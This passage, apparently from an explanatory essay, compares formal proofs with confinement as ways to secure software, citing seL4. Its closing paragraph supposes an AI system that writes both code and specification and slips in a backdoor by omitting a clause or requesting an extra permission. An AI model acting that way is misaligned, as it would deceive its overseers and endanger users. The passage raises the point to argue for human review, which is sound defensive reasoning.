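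| What they must trust | The checker, the hardware and any unverified supporting code | The runtime or operating system, and the hardware |

Confinement takes much less work than a proof and is already available for most software, so it is the natural first step. It works best for programs with a narrow job, such as decompressing files or displaying fonts. It helps less with a payroll program, which needs its most dangerous permission, paying people, to do its job. A proof is worth the effort for such a program, provided somebody can specify who should receive what.

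Proofs and confinement also complement each other. If a sorting function has no access to the network, a proof about it need not cover the network. One proof about the confining system can protect against any number of unverified programs. seL4 uses this arrangement to run critical applications next to untrusted ones. The proof has to cover only the microkernel, which changes far less often than the programs that run on it.

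People still have to read the specification for a proof, or the list of permissions for confinement. An AI system can draft either one and explain it in plain language. But if the same system also writes the code and nobody else examines the draft, it can leave room for a backdoor by omitting one clause or requesting one extra permission. A bank employee who cannot read code could still object to a specification that exempts accounts beginning with 99.
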